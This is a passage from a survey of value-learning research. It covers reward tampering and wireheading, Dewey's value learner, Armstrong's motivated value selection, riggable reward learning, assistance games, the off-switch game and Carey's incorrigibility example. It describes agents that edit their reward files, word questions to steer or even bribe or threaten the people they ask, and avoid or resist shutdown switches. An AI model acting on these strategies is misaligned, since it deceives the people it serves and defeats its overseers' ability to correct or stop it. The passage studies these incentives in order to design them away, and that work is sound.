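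Another reply is to use evidence other than actions. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that choices are a poor definition of values. In a task called Less Is More, children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule, and it would be odd to conclude that they want fewer treats. Sotala also cites research showing that wanting and liking involve separate brain processes, and that either can change without the other.

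He proposes that a program should look for the concepts to which people attach good or bad feelings, and give more weight to liking than to wanting. He calls this a preliminary conjecture and reports no test of a program built on it. The proposal also brings back the problem it was meant to avoid, because giving priority to liking is itself a normative assumption. Believing what people say about their preferences is also a normative assumption, because speaking is an action, and an anti-rational person would misreport her wants as reliably as she acts against them.

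The remaining reply is to learn the biases from data with the help of some extra information. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to plan as the demonstrator does, then used it to infer rewards. To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they either gave the network some tasks with known rewards or assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. With simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds, learning the planner could give more accurate rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The experiment leaves open whether a better network would reverse that result. Known rewards are also hard to obtain outside a simulation, since they are what the observer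 is trying to infer.

Rohin Shah, who led that work, had become less enthusiastic about the approach by January 2019. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019), he suggested that an AI system might infer and follow human norms. He thought norms were probably much easier to infer than values, because most people seem to pick them up accurately. This is close to Weld's 2015 proposal for a planner bound by social norms. The observer has less to infer under this approach, but a program can't work out which files its user wants it to write from a norm against deleting other people's files.

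Based on their theorems, Skalse and Abate recommend that designers check a learned reward carefully before using it, combine demonstrations with other kinds of data, and consider agents that act cautiously because their reward may be wrong. Their examples include the side-effect penalties of Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues.

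## Agents uncertain about their own goal, and their incentive to influence what they learn

An agent that may have the wrong goal can keep several candidate goals and weigh each by its probability. Ramachandran and Amir's program did this with the rewards of a person it was watching. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed treating an agent's own goal the same way, and called such an agent a value learner. A value learner has a reason to ask people what they want, but it can also have a reason to influence their answers.

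Ten years earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI system should treat what its programmers tell it about its goals as evidence about the right goals, and be able to revise its goals later. Dewey turned this idea of an uncertain goal into a rule for choosing actions.

### Serving the reward signal

Dewey began by criticising reinforcement learning. A designer who trains an agent with rewards hopes that it will do the task to get them. Dewey argued that in the real world such an agent's only goal is to maximise the rewards it expects. This is not a human goal, so a very capable agent would often work against the people it was meant to serve.

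Suppose the office worker gives her mail agent a point for each good reply. Once the agent can edit the file that stores the points, it can get more points by editing the file than from any reply, and it also has a reason to stop her from changing the file back.

Researchers call this wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares it to a 1954 experiment in which rats kept pressing a button that stimulated the pleasure centre of their brains until they forgot to eat. The paper also mentions a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run any code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable enough agent could use the bug to set its own score.

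Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made a similar argument in 2011. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with anything it chooses, and argued that a reward maximiser would use it to show itself the highest reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical learning agents, includes a reinforcement learner that wireheads. The demonstration illustrates the argument but is not evidence about how often ordinary trained programs would do the same.

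### A utility function over histories

Dewey compared agents by the sums they maximise. Let h be a complete history, meaning everything the agent does and observes up to some final step m. A reward maximiser picks the action a with the highest value of

Σₕ P(h | past, a) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

where P(h | past, a) is the probability of the history h, given what has happened so far and the action a. Dewey's observation-utility maximiser replaces the rewards with a fixed utility function U:

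Σₕ P(h | past, a) × U(h)

A sum of rewards is also a number attached to a history, but rewards reach the agent from outside, so it can raise them by interfering with their source. U is part of the agent's rule for comparing futures. If the mail agent considers rewriting U so that every history scores 1,000, it uses its present U to evaluate the future that would follow. That future gets a low score because nobody answers the mail.

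A utility function over observations can still reward false ones. If U counts the messages of thanks in the inbox, the agent could write them itself. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed defining the utility function over the state of the environment instead, as represented in the agent's internal model. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, find this convincing. A chess program that values winning positions gains nothing by altering its sensors to show a win when it has lost.

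The drawback is that the designer has to write the utility function, which is difficult for a goal such as making people happy. The function also has to refer to the agent's internal picture of the world. If that picture is inside a neural network, the designer may not know which part of it represents a person.

### The value learner

Dewey's value learner has a whole set of candidate utility functions. It picks the action with the highest value of

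Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

The second sum runs over the candidates. The terms are these:

- P(h | past, a) is the probability of a history, as before.
- U(h) is the score that one candidate gives to that history.
- P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given all the evidence in h.

The designer supplies a rule for P(U | h), which could come from inverse reinforcement learning, direct answers to questions or some other kind of evidence. Asking questions is worthwhile for the agent because the rule uses the evidence it will have at the end of the history, not just the evidence it has now.

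Suppose a client wants a delivery date. The agent can send the date it has on file or check it first. The agent thinks the worker is equally likely to care more about speed or more about accuracy.

| Action | Score if she cares more about speed | Score if she cares more about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Send at once | 10 | 0 |
| Check first | 4 | 8 |

Sending at once has an expected score of 5, and checking first has an expected score of 6. If the agent asks her and then does whatever suits her answer, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. If the delay lowers the score by 1 point, asking is still best, with an expected score of 8. An observation-utility maximiser with a fixed U would never ask, because its goal is not in doubt.

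*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses mathematics to analyze what such learning is worth, and relates the question to ethical deliberation.

### What the formula leaves open

Dewey claimed that a value learner can learn and maximise any utility function, provided that its designers tell it what counts as evidence. He did not specify the candidate utility functions or the rule for P(U | h), which are the hardest parts. In the example, somebody has already decided that the worker cares about either speed or accuracy. If she cares most about not bothering the warehouse with another query, no answer will lead the agent to conclude this.

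Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, asks what it would take to train a system on examples of good and bad outcomes, much as programmers train an image classifier on labelled pictures. He describes several difficulties:

- Missing examples. In a well-known parable, a program learned to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It had really learned to tell a cloudy day from a sunny one. A program trained on scenes of happy and suffering people might likewise learn to value anything human-shaped that looks happy, and build smiling robots, because nobody thought to include robots among the bad examples.
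- Irrelevant questions. The program could ask its operators about whatever the examples leave unclear, but it might spend a week on wind patterns and another on altitude before asking whether the happy figures need brains.
- Changes in the program's picture of the world. Suppose programmers define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. If the program later replaces its theory of atoms with one of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no carbon atoms anywhere and treat all outcomes as equally good.
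- Removal of the learning mechanism. A program that already values smiling robots may predict that more examples would change its mind. By its current ratings that would be a loss, so it may disable its own learning.

Dewey's formula partly answers the last of these, because it does not judge the future by current ratings, but the other three remain. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any method of learning values needs assumptions that behaviour alone cannot supply, so Dewey's formula is no worse than other methods in this respect. Still, it can be applied only once somebody has decided what counts as evidence about values. Soares suggests that studying how people learn concepts from a few examples might help, or that a system could build a model of its operators and infer their preferences from it.

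### Whether trained agents aim at reward

Alexander Turner questioned the criticism of reinforcement learning in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), arguing that a trained agent need not come to want reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent that earned points for good replies may therefore learn to write good replies without coming to want points. If it never edited the points file during training, reward has not strengthened any tendency to do so.

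The argument for wireheading applies to agents that optimise a reward signal, which is how Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement learning agent. A program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest is such an agent by construction. Whether training produces such an agent in other cases is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on what the agent happens to try. If it edits the file that records its reward once during training and gets a high reward, training will strengthen that behaviour too.

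Turner's objection also limits Dewey's remedy, because a formula for a good value learner doesn't show that any training process would produce one. Everitt and colleagues address only outer alignment, meaning whether the training objective is right, not whether the trained program adopts it.

### The biased question

Even an agent that follows Dewey's formula exactly can have a bad incentive. Suppose it has two candidate utility functions, u₁ and u₂, each with probability one half. It can score 10 by u₁ if it ends up pursuing u₁, but only 2 by u₂ if it ends up pursuing u₂. It can ask the worker which one is right, and under the designer's rule it believes whatever she answers.

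If the agent asks honestly, it expects

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

If it can word the question so that she is certain to answer "u₁", it expects

1 × 10 = 10

So it biases the question. It has no prior attachment to u₁, which is simply the easier of the two to satisfy.

An agent that treated what the worker wants as a matter of fact would not gain from asking a leading question. If the worker would answer "u₁" whatever she wanted, her answer carries no information, and the probability of u₁ remains one half. If pursuing u₁ also achieves nothing by the standard of u₂, the plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, less than the 6 from asking honestly. The incentive comes from a rule for P(U | h) that takes the answer at face value even when the history includes a leading question. Dewey's formula works with either rule, so the designer has to choose a good one.

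*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways a capable agent could influence the answer to a question it asks. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, use ambiguous words, or pick hypothetical cases that push people towards one reply. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten them, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answer.

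### Cake or death

Armstrong called this behaviour motivated value selection and illustrated it with an example based on a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It assigns a probability of one half to cakes being good and one half to deaths being good, and it can ask which is good.

The simplest mistake is to have the agent judge its future actions by its present values. If it asks, there is an even chance that it will bake one cake, worth 0.5 by its present mixed values, and an even chance that it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and scores 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. The remedy is to judge each outcome by the values the agent will have after hearing the answer. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, more than the 1.5 for not asking, so the agent asks. Armstrong notes in a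 footnote that Dewey's paper partly mixes the two approaches, because it doesn't distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent.

The corrected agent still misbehaves if it can predict the answer. Suppose it knows that people will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and value it fully, scoring 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split, so it can cause three deaths and score 1.5. It therefore avoids the question. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have made an effort to ask.

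Armstrong's remedy borrows from probability theory. A consistent reasoner can't expect evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. If it knew that tomorrow's evidence would convince it of something, it should believe it today. He required the same of values, for every candidate u and every action a:

E[P(u is right) after a] = P(u is right) now

He called this the conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn, since an honest answer may move a probability from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, and the average of those two is still 0.5. With the biased question, the probability of u₁ is certain to go from 0.5 to 1, which breaks the condition.

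Armstrong then found a loophole in this condition. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easy option or one of the hard option, but doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easy. A reliable source will tell it that the right option is the hard one. If the agent listens, it will make one of the hard option and score 1. If it doesn't, it will make three of the easy option, which it will value at 1.5 because it considers cake and death equally likely to be right. So it avoids the source. Yet listening would leave cake and death each as likely as before to be right, so the condition holds. To close the loophole, the condition has to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are easy", as well as overall. Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition, and thought it might be too strict to be useful.

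### An agent that is indifferent to a change of goal

He therefore described a cruder agent that pursues one utility function at a time and switches when it receives a signal. To remove any reason to seek or resist the signal, the designer compensates the agent for the change. When it switches from u to v, its score becomes

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

The second term subtracts the value the agent expects from its new goal, and the third adds the value it would have expected from the old one. Suppose the agent expects 6 if it keeps pursuing u. If it switches to a goal from which it expects 10, it gets 10 − 10 + 6 = 6. If it expects only 2 from the new goal, it gets 2 − 2 + 6 = 6. The agent therefore gains nothing by influencing which signal it receives. After the switch, the two correction terms are constants, so the agent pursues v as fully as if it had never had another goal.

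"No switch" has a meaning only if the signal passes through a device with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. Armstrong first used this arrangement in 2010 to make an agent indifferent to a shutdown button.

Indifference has costs, some of which Armstrong acknowledges:

- The agent makes no preparation for its next goal. If it will switch tomorrow from answering mail to booking rooms, it will delete the room calendar tonight if that speeds up the mail even slightly.
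- It has no reason to protect the mechanism that receives the signal. It might take the mechanism apart for materials, or create other programs that lack one.
- It has no reason to ask what its goal should be, which was the main attraction of a value learner. A designer can add a preference for learning, but that upsets the balance.

### Comparing two predictions of the reward

Everitt and Hutter looked for a constraint that an agent could check against its own beliefs. Their agent receives rewards from a person and treats them as evidence about her utility function. If she gives a reward of 1 in some situation, the agent rules out every candidate utility function that assigns that situation a different value. Everitt and Hutter prove that learning this way does not, by itself, change the agent's choices, because it values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

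They show the problem with a chess program that has two candidate utility functions, of which u₁ is the right one.

| Candidate | Probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The program can lose on purpose and alter its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only u₂ gives 1 to a lost position, so the program concludes that u₂ is right and scores the loss at 1. A neutral position scores 0 under both candidates, so the program loses on purpose. As with the biased question, the program influences what it learns, here by altering the answer before receiving it.

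The solution uses two predictions of the reward r in a state s:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report r.
- C(r | s) is the total probability of the candidates that assign r to that state.

The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree for every reward in every state the action might lead to. With the altered sensor, a report of 1 is certain, so B is 1. But only u₂ gives 1 to a lost position, so C is 1/3, and the action is forbidden. If the program loses without altering the sensor, B and C are both 1/3. That action is allowed, but it is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

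The constraint works because it makes the agent's expected belief in each candidate after the reward equal to its belief before. This is a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. The value of a permitted action then comes to

Σₛ B(s | a) × Σᵤ C(u) × u(s)

where B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, and C(u) is the agent's present probability for u. The reported reward no longer appears, so the agent can't gain by altering it. It can still learn from the reward that it receives.

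Everitt and Hutter tested this in a simulation with 20 states, some of which corrupted the reward signal. The reward maximiser always went to a state where the signal falsely showed the maximum of 3. Under most settings, every action the constrained agent was permitted to take led to a state with an uncorrupted signal. This confirms that the mathematics works as intended in a case simple enough to calculate, but the agent took only one action and received one reward. They left longer sequences to later work.

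The designer also has to make sure that B and C agree whenever the sensor is working, which requires a few situations where the designer knows it works. Two were enough in the simulation. The test can also miss a sensor stuck at 0, because both candidates predict 0 in the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter rely on the assumption that an agent with nothing to gain from breaking its sensor is unlikely to break it by accident. They also warn that the simplest forms of inverse reinforcement learning have the same weakness, since an agent could alter what it sees of a person's behaviour to make her seem easier to please.

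### Rigging what the agent learns

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define more generally when an agent can manipulate what it learns. The agent they consider learns its reward function while trying to maximize it. Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and gives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

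A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after a history h. It is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. It is uninfluenceable if there is a fact of the matter about which reward function is right, fixed by the environment, and the agent's actions only help to reveal it:

P(R | h) = Σ over environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

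Whether the child's learning process meets these conditions depends on what the parents might say.

| What the parents will answer | Kind of process |
|---|---|
| The same as each other, with either answer equally likely | Uninfluenceable: asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Any of the four combinations, all equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable: the odds are even with either parent, but when they disagree, the choice of parent settles the answer |
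| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable: the child picks a career by picking a parent |

The biased question is riggable in the same way as the last row. Riggable processes can also lead to waste. Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 point, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, for a total of 10 − 1 = 9, because the father would say "doctor" and leave a reward of only 1. Yet asking the mother is worse by both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such waste, and that every riggable process does under some reassignment of the reward functions.

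An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays in a chess game. Normally the agent is rewarded if that colour wins, but before the toss it can swap the reward functions, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance of ending up with the reward function for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the reward functions and loses deliberately.

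Armstrong and colleagues also prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one. This is only limited reassurance, because the uninfluenceable process may use strange reward functions. In the example of the child with four equally likely combinations, one of these functions is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

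### Asking what the answer would have been

A proposed remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent can't affect. If a designer tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write one itself. The designer can remove the incentive to do this by telling the agent to maximise what the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent then gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because its own writing gives no information about what the person would have written.

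Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a grid of 12 squares. Money is one square north of the agent, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent accepts the answer of the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent pursues the goal the mother would name if it went to her, and both agents are scored on that goal.

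| What the parents will answer | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear "banker", then back for the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four combinations, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

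In the first row, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer but has to hear it before the answer counts. In the second, it avoids asking a question because the answer would be unwelcome. Until it asks, its reward is an even mixture of the two careers, so it values the money at 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. Each agent is a simple program on a tiny grid and behaves as its learning rule implies. The results show that the faults follow from the rule and don't require great intelligence.

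The counterfactual rule depends on a good model of what would have happened. The designer also has to define terms such as "ask" and "parent" precisely enough for a program, a problem Armstrong and colleagues leave unsolved. They also accept that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, even though they wanted a learning agent because they couldn't write down everything in advance.

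### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The algebra above requires the designer to write out every history. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) offer a quicker check in *Agent Incentives*, using a causal influence diagram. The diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and each other relevant variable. An arrow from one node to another means the first can affect the second, and an arrow from a variable into the decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

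To find out whether the agent might have a reason to control some variable X, the designer looks for a path of arrows of this form:

decision → … → X → … → utility

If no such path exists, the agent can't improve its score by influencing X. Everitt and colleagues call the incentive to do so an instrumental control incentive, and prove that the test identifies every such incentive that the diagram's structure allows.

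The main example is a program that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks on, so a path runs from the program's decision through her opinions to the score. The program may therefore show her posts that stir up strong emotions if this makes her clicks easier to predict. Her original opinions also affect the score, but no path runs from the decision to them because the program can't change the past.

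The formal definition separates the effects of a decision. Suppose the best policy shows the user inflammatory posts, and she clicks on half of them. If she saw the same posts but held the opinions she would have had after reading ordinary ones, she would click on only a third. Part of the policy's score therefore comes from changing her opinions, so the agent has an incentive to change them.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Her later opinions then don't affect the score, so the program gains nothing by changing them, but it still has a reason to find posts she would like. The fix fails if the designer trains the model on clicks from users whose opinions the program has already changed, because the predictions will reflect that influence.

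The same method shows what is wrong with the biased question. If the agent takes the answer at face value, the diagram contains this path:

question → answer → learned utility function → score

If the worker's preferences are a fixed fact about the world, the score depends on them directly, and the answer matters only because it guides what the agent does next:

question → answer → agent's next action → score

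A path to the score still runs through the answer, so the agent still has a reason to influence it. But Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that if every path from a variable to the score goes through the agent's own later actions, the only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. So the agent would word its question clearly, because a misleading answer would make its next action worse.

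Everitt and colleagues compare this work to mechanism design, which is mainly concerned with participants who have private information, whereas a designer who builds the agent is more concerned with what the agent can affect. The diagrams show which effects are possible but not how strong they are, so they can rule out an incentive but can't establish that a particular agent will act on one. They also depend on the designer drawing the right arrows. If the designer wrongly assumes that the wording of a question can't sway the worker's answer, the diagram will have no arrow from question to answer, and the test won't reveal the problem.

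## Assistance games: a person and a machine pursuing the person's goal

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches a person who acts as if the machine weren't there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person and the machine players in the same game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. Russell had proposed this extension of inverse reinforcement learning in his 2015 grant abstract.

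Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in the simpler plan of having a robot watch a person and adopt her reward function. First, a robot that watched someone who wanted coffee every morning would come to want coffee for itself. Giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising her reward, whatever that turns out to be, easily fixes this. Second, a person who simply makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot poorly. A good teacher would explain the steps and point out where the spare supplies are, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. A model in which the person ignores the robot cannot include this teaching or these questions.

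### The rules of the game

An assistance game extends a Markov decision process to two players. It has these parts:

- S, the states of the world;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and the robot;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, where each θ in the set describes one thing the person might want;
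- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each starting state and parameter;
- γ, the discount factor.

At the start, s₀ and θ are drawn at random, and only the person learns θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see each other's action. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected discounted reward.

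The person teaches and the robot learns when doing so raises the reward they share, though the game's rules require neither. In the related principal–agent problem from economics, an employer designs pay for an employee who has desires of his own. The robot in an assistance game has no competing desires, so any conflict with the person comes from what it doesn't know.

Games in which each player has private information are usually extremely hard to solve. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ. An imagined coordinator sees everything that both players see. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that names an action for every possible θ. The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which a single decision-maker can't see the whole state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that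 this POMDP needs only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, or 20,000 if there are 1,000 states of the world and 20 possible goals. The robot can therefore play its part perfectly by keeping track of only the current state and the probability of each θ.

The reduced problem is still hard. If the person has three actions and there are 20 possible goals, the coordinator has about 3.5 billion rules to choose from at each step. The reduction also assumes that somebody can program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible for the person.

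### Paperclips and staples

In their own example, a person and a robot each move once. The person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she values staples slightly more. If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each.

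| What she does | Value of her items | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as if alone: two staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| Teaches: one of each | 1 | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own move and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Under the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. If she acted as if she were alone, she would do so only when θ was exactly 0.5.

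This proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot is programmed to treat demonstrations as expert. In this example, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, averaged over all values of θ, because few of those values fall in that range.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer difference in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted alone, using a reward it had inferred by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. An expert demonstrator collected as much reward as possible. An instructive one chose the path that maximised

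reward along the path − η × (difference from the typical features)²

where the typical features are those the robot would expect to see, on average, from somebody with the true θ, and η sets how much teaching counts. In one illustrated run, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstrator visited both good areas.

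The experiment used 500 random reward functions with three features and with ten. The instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by not knowing θ, the error in its predicted paths and the error in its inferred rewards. The F-statistics, which would be near 1 if the type of demonstration made no difference, were all above 962. The robot learned best when it expected the person to be moderately reliable. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same path for it to tell them apart. The experiment shows how much good teaching could help, but the demonstrators were programs that knew how the robot learned, so it doesn't show how well people teach.

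### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal changes this. Their machine is considering an action worth U to the person, and it doesn't know U. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U;
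- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- wait, so that the person can either allow the action, for U, or switch the machine off, for 0.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

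The machine therefore does better by 4.8 if it leaves the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person judges the action perfectly, the incentive to leave the switch alone is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Earlier schemes, such as Armstrong's compensation for a change of goal, were designed only to make a machine indifferent to its switch.

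The incentive exists because the person's decision depends on U. If the machine treated the switch as a random event that let the action through with probability p, waiting would be worth 1.2p and the machine would never prefer to wait.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e

This falls below 1.2 once e passes about 0.44, and the machine should then act without her. The limit is lower when the machine is more confident. If the probability that the action is good rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the limit falls to about 6 per cent, and if the machine is certain that the action is good, any chance of error is enough. People would sometimes want a machine to act this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to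 preschool to offer the child an off switch, because the right action is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of it.

They also considered a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises with U, and P(correction) is the chance that she overrides the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would lose if her corrections were random. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumption of a normal distribution, solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on five statistics.

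Too much uncertainty makes a machine less useful, because a machine that knows nothing about what a person wants can't pick a sensible action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

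In both games the machine learns from what a person does. Writing a reward function is also an action, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treated the function a designer writes as evidence of what she wants.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only lawns and paths in mind, so she doesn't deliberately choose a reward value for lava. If the robot then encounters lava and takes the reward function literally, it may drive straight in.

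Inverse reward design assumes that Alice chose a function that works well in the environment she was thinking of:

P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to e^(β × V)

V measures how good the resulting behaviour would be in that environment by her true reward, and β measures how competent she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Alice's environment had no lava, so she would have written the same function whether she hated lava or liked it. Her function therefore gives the robot information about the value of grass and dirt, but not of lava.

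A robot that knows it is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose the direct route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour around it takes nine. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and lava is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20.

| Route | Average reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −5 | −25 |
| Detour | −9 | −9 |

A robot that maximises average reward still crosses the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the route with the best worst case. But they acknowledge that it would also avoid pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, if Alice hadn't mentioned them, and suggest that the robot should ask her.

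They trained the robot on maps of 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, then tested it on maps with 5 per cent lava. The robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed during training, but on the test maps some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took the reward literally went to those squares, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, each square produced 50 numerical readings and none of them stood for lava. The method still helped, but every robot did much worse when Alice based her reward on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets.

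Inverse reward design helps only with mistakes that don't show up in the designer's own environment. The mail agent's empty-inbox reward failed in the situation its designer had in mind. The method would assume that she was reasonably good at writing rewards and conclude that she probably wanted the client's message archived.

### When the machine's model is wrong

The off-switch result depends on the machine having correct beliefs about what the person might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to defer.

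In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and can tell the machine what to do. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed the wrong sign, and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead. That formula makes the risky action worth 2 or 54, more than the safe action in either case. The faulty machine can still infer θ from the person's instructions, but it takes the risky action whatever θ is.

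The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases. The person loses 50 in each of them, which is an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. The other cases add at most 1.45 to the average, so the person would do better not to use the machine. Adding an option to shut down, worth 0, doesn't help, because the faulty machine compares 0 with 54 and doesn't choose to shut down.

Carey then gave the machine a fixed instruction to shut down on command. The person can now order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. However, a faulty machine will avoid the situation where the switch works if it can, which makes the expected result negative again. With a large reward for accepting shutdown, the machine shut down even when it was working properly. With a reward that made it indifferent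 to shutdown, it still avoided the switch if doing so brought a trivial benefit.

These numbers show that deference can fail, but they don't measure how often it would. Carey argues more generally that people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about. A switch that works only if the machine has the right reward function and prior may fail then. Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify.

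### When learning ends

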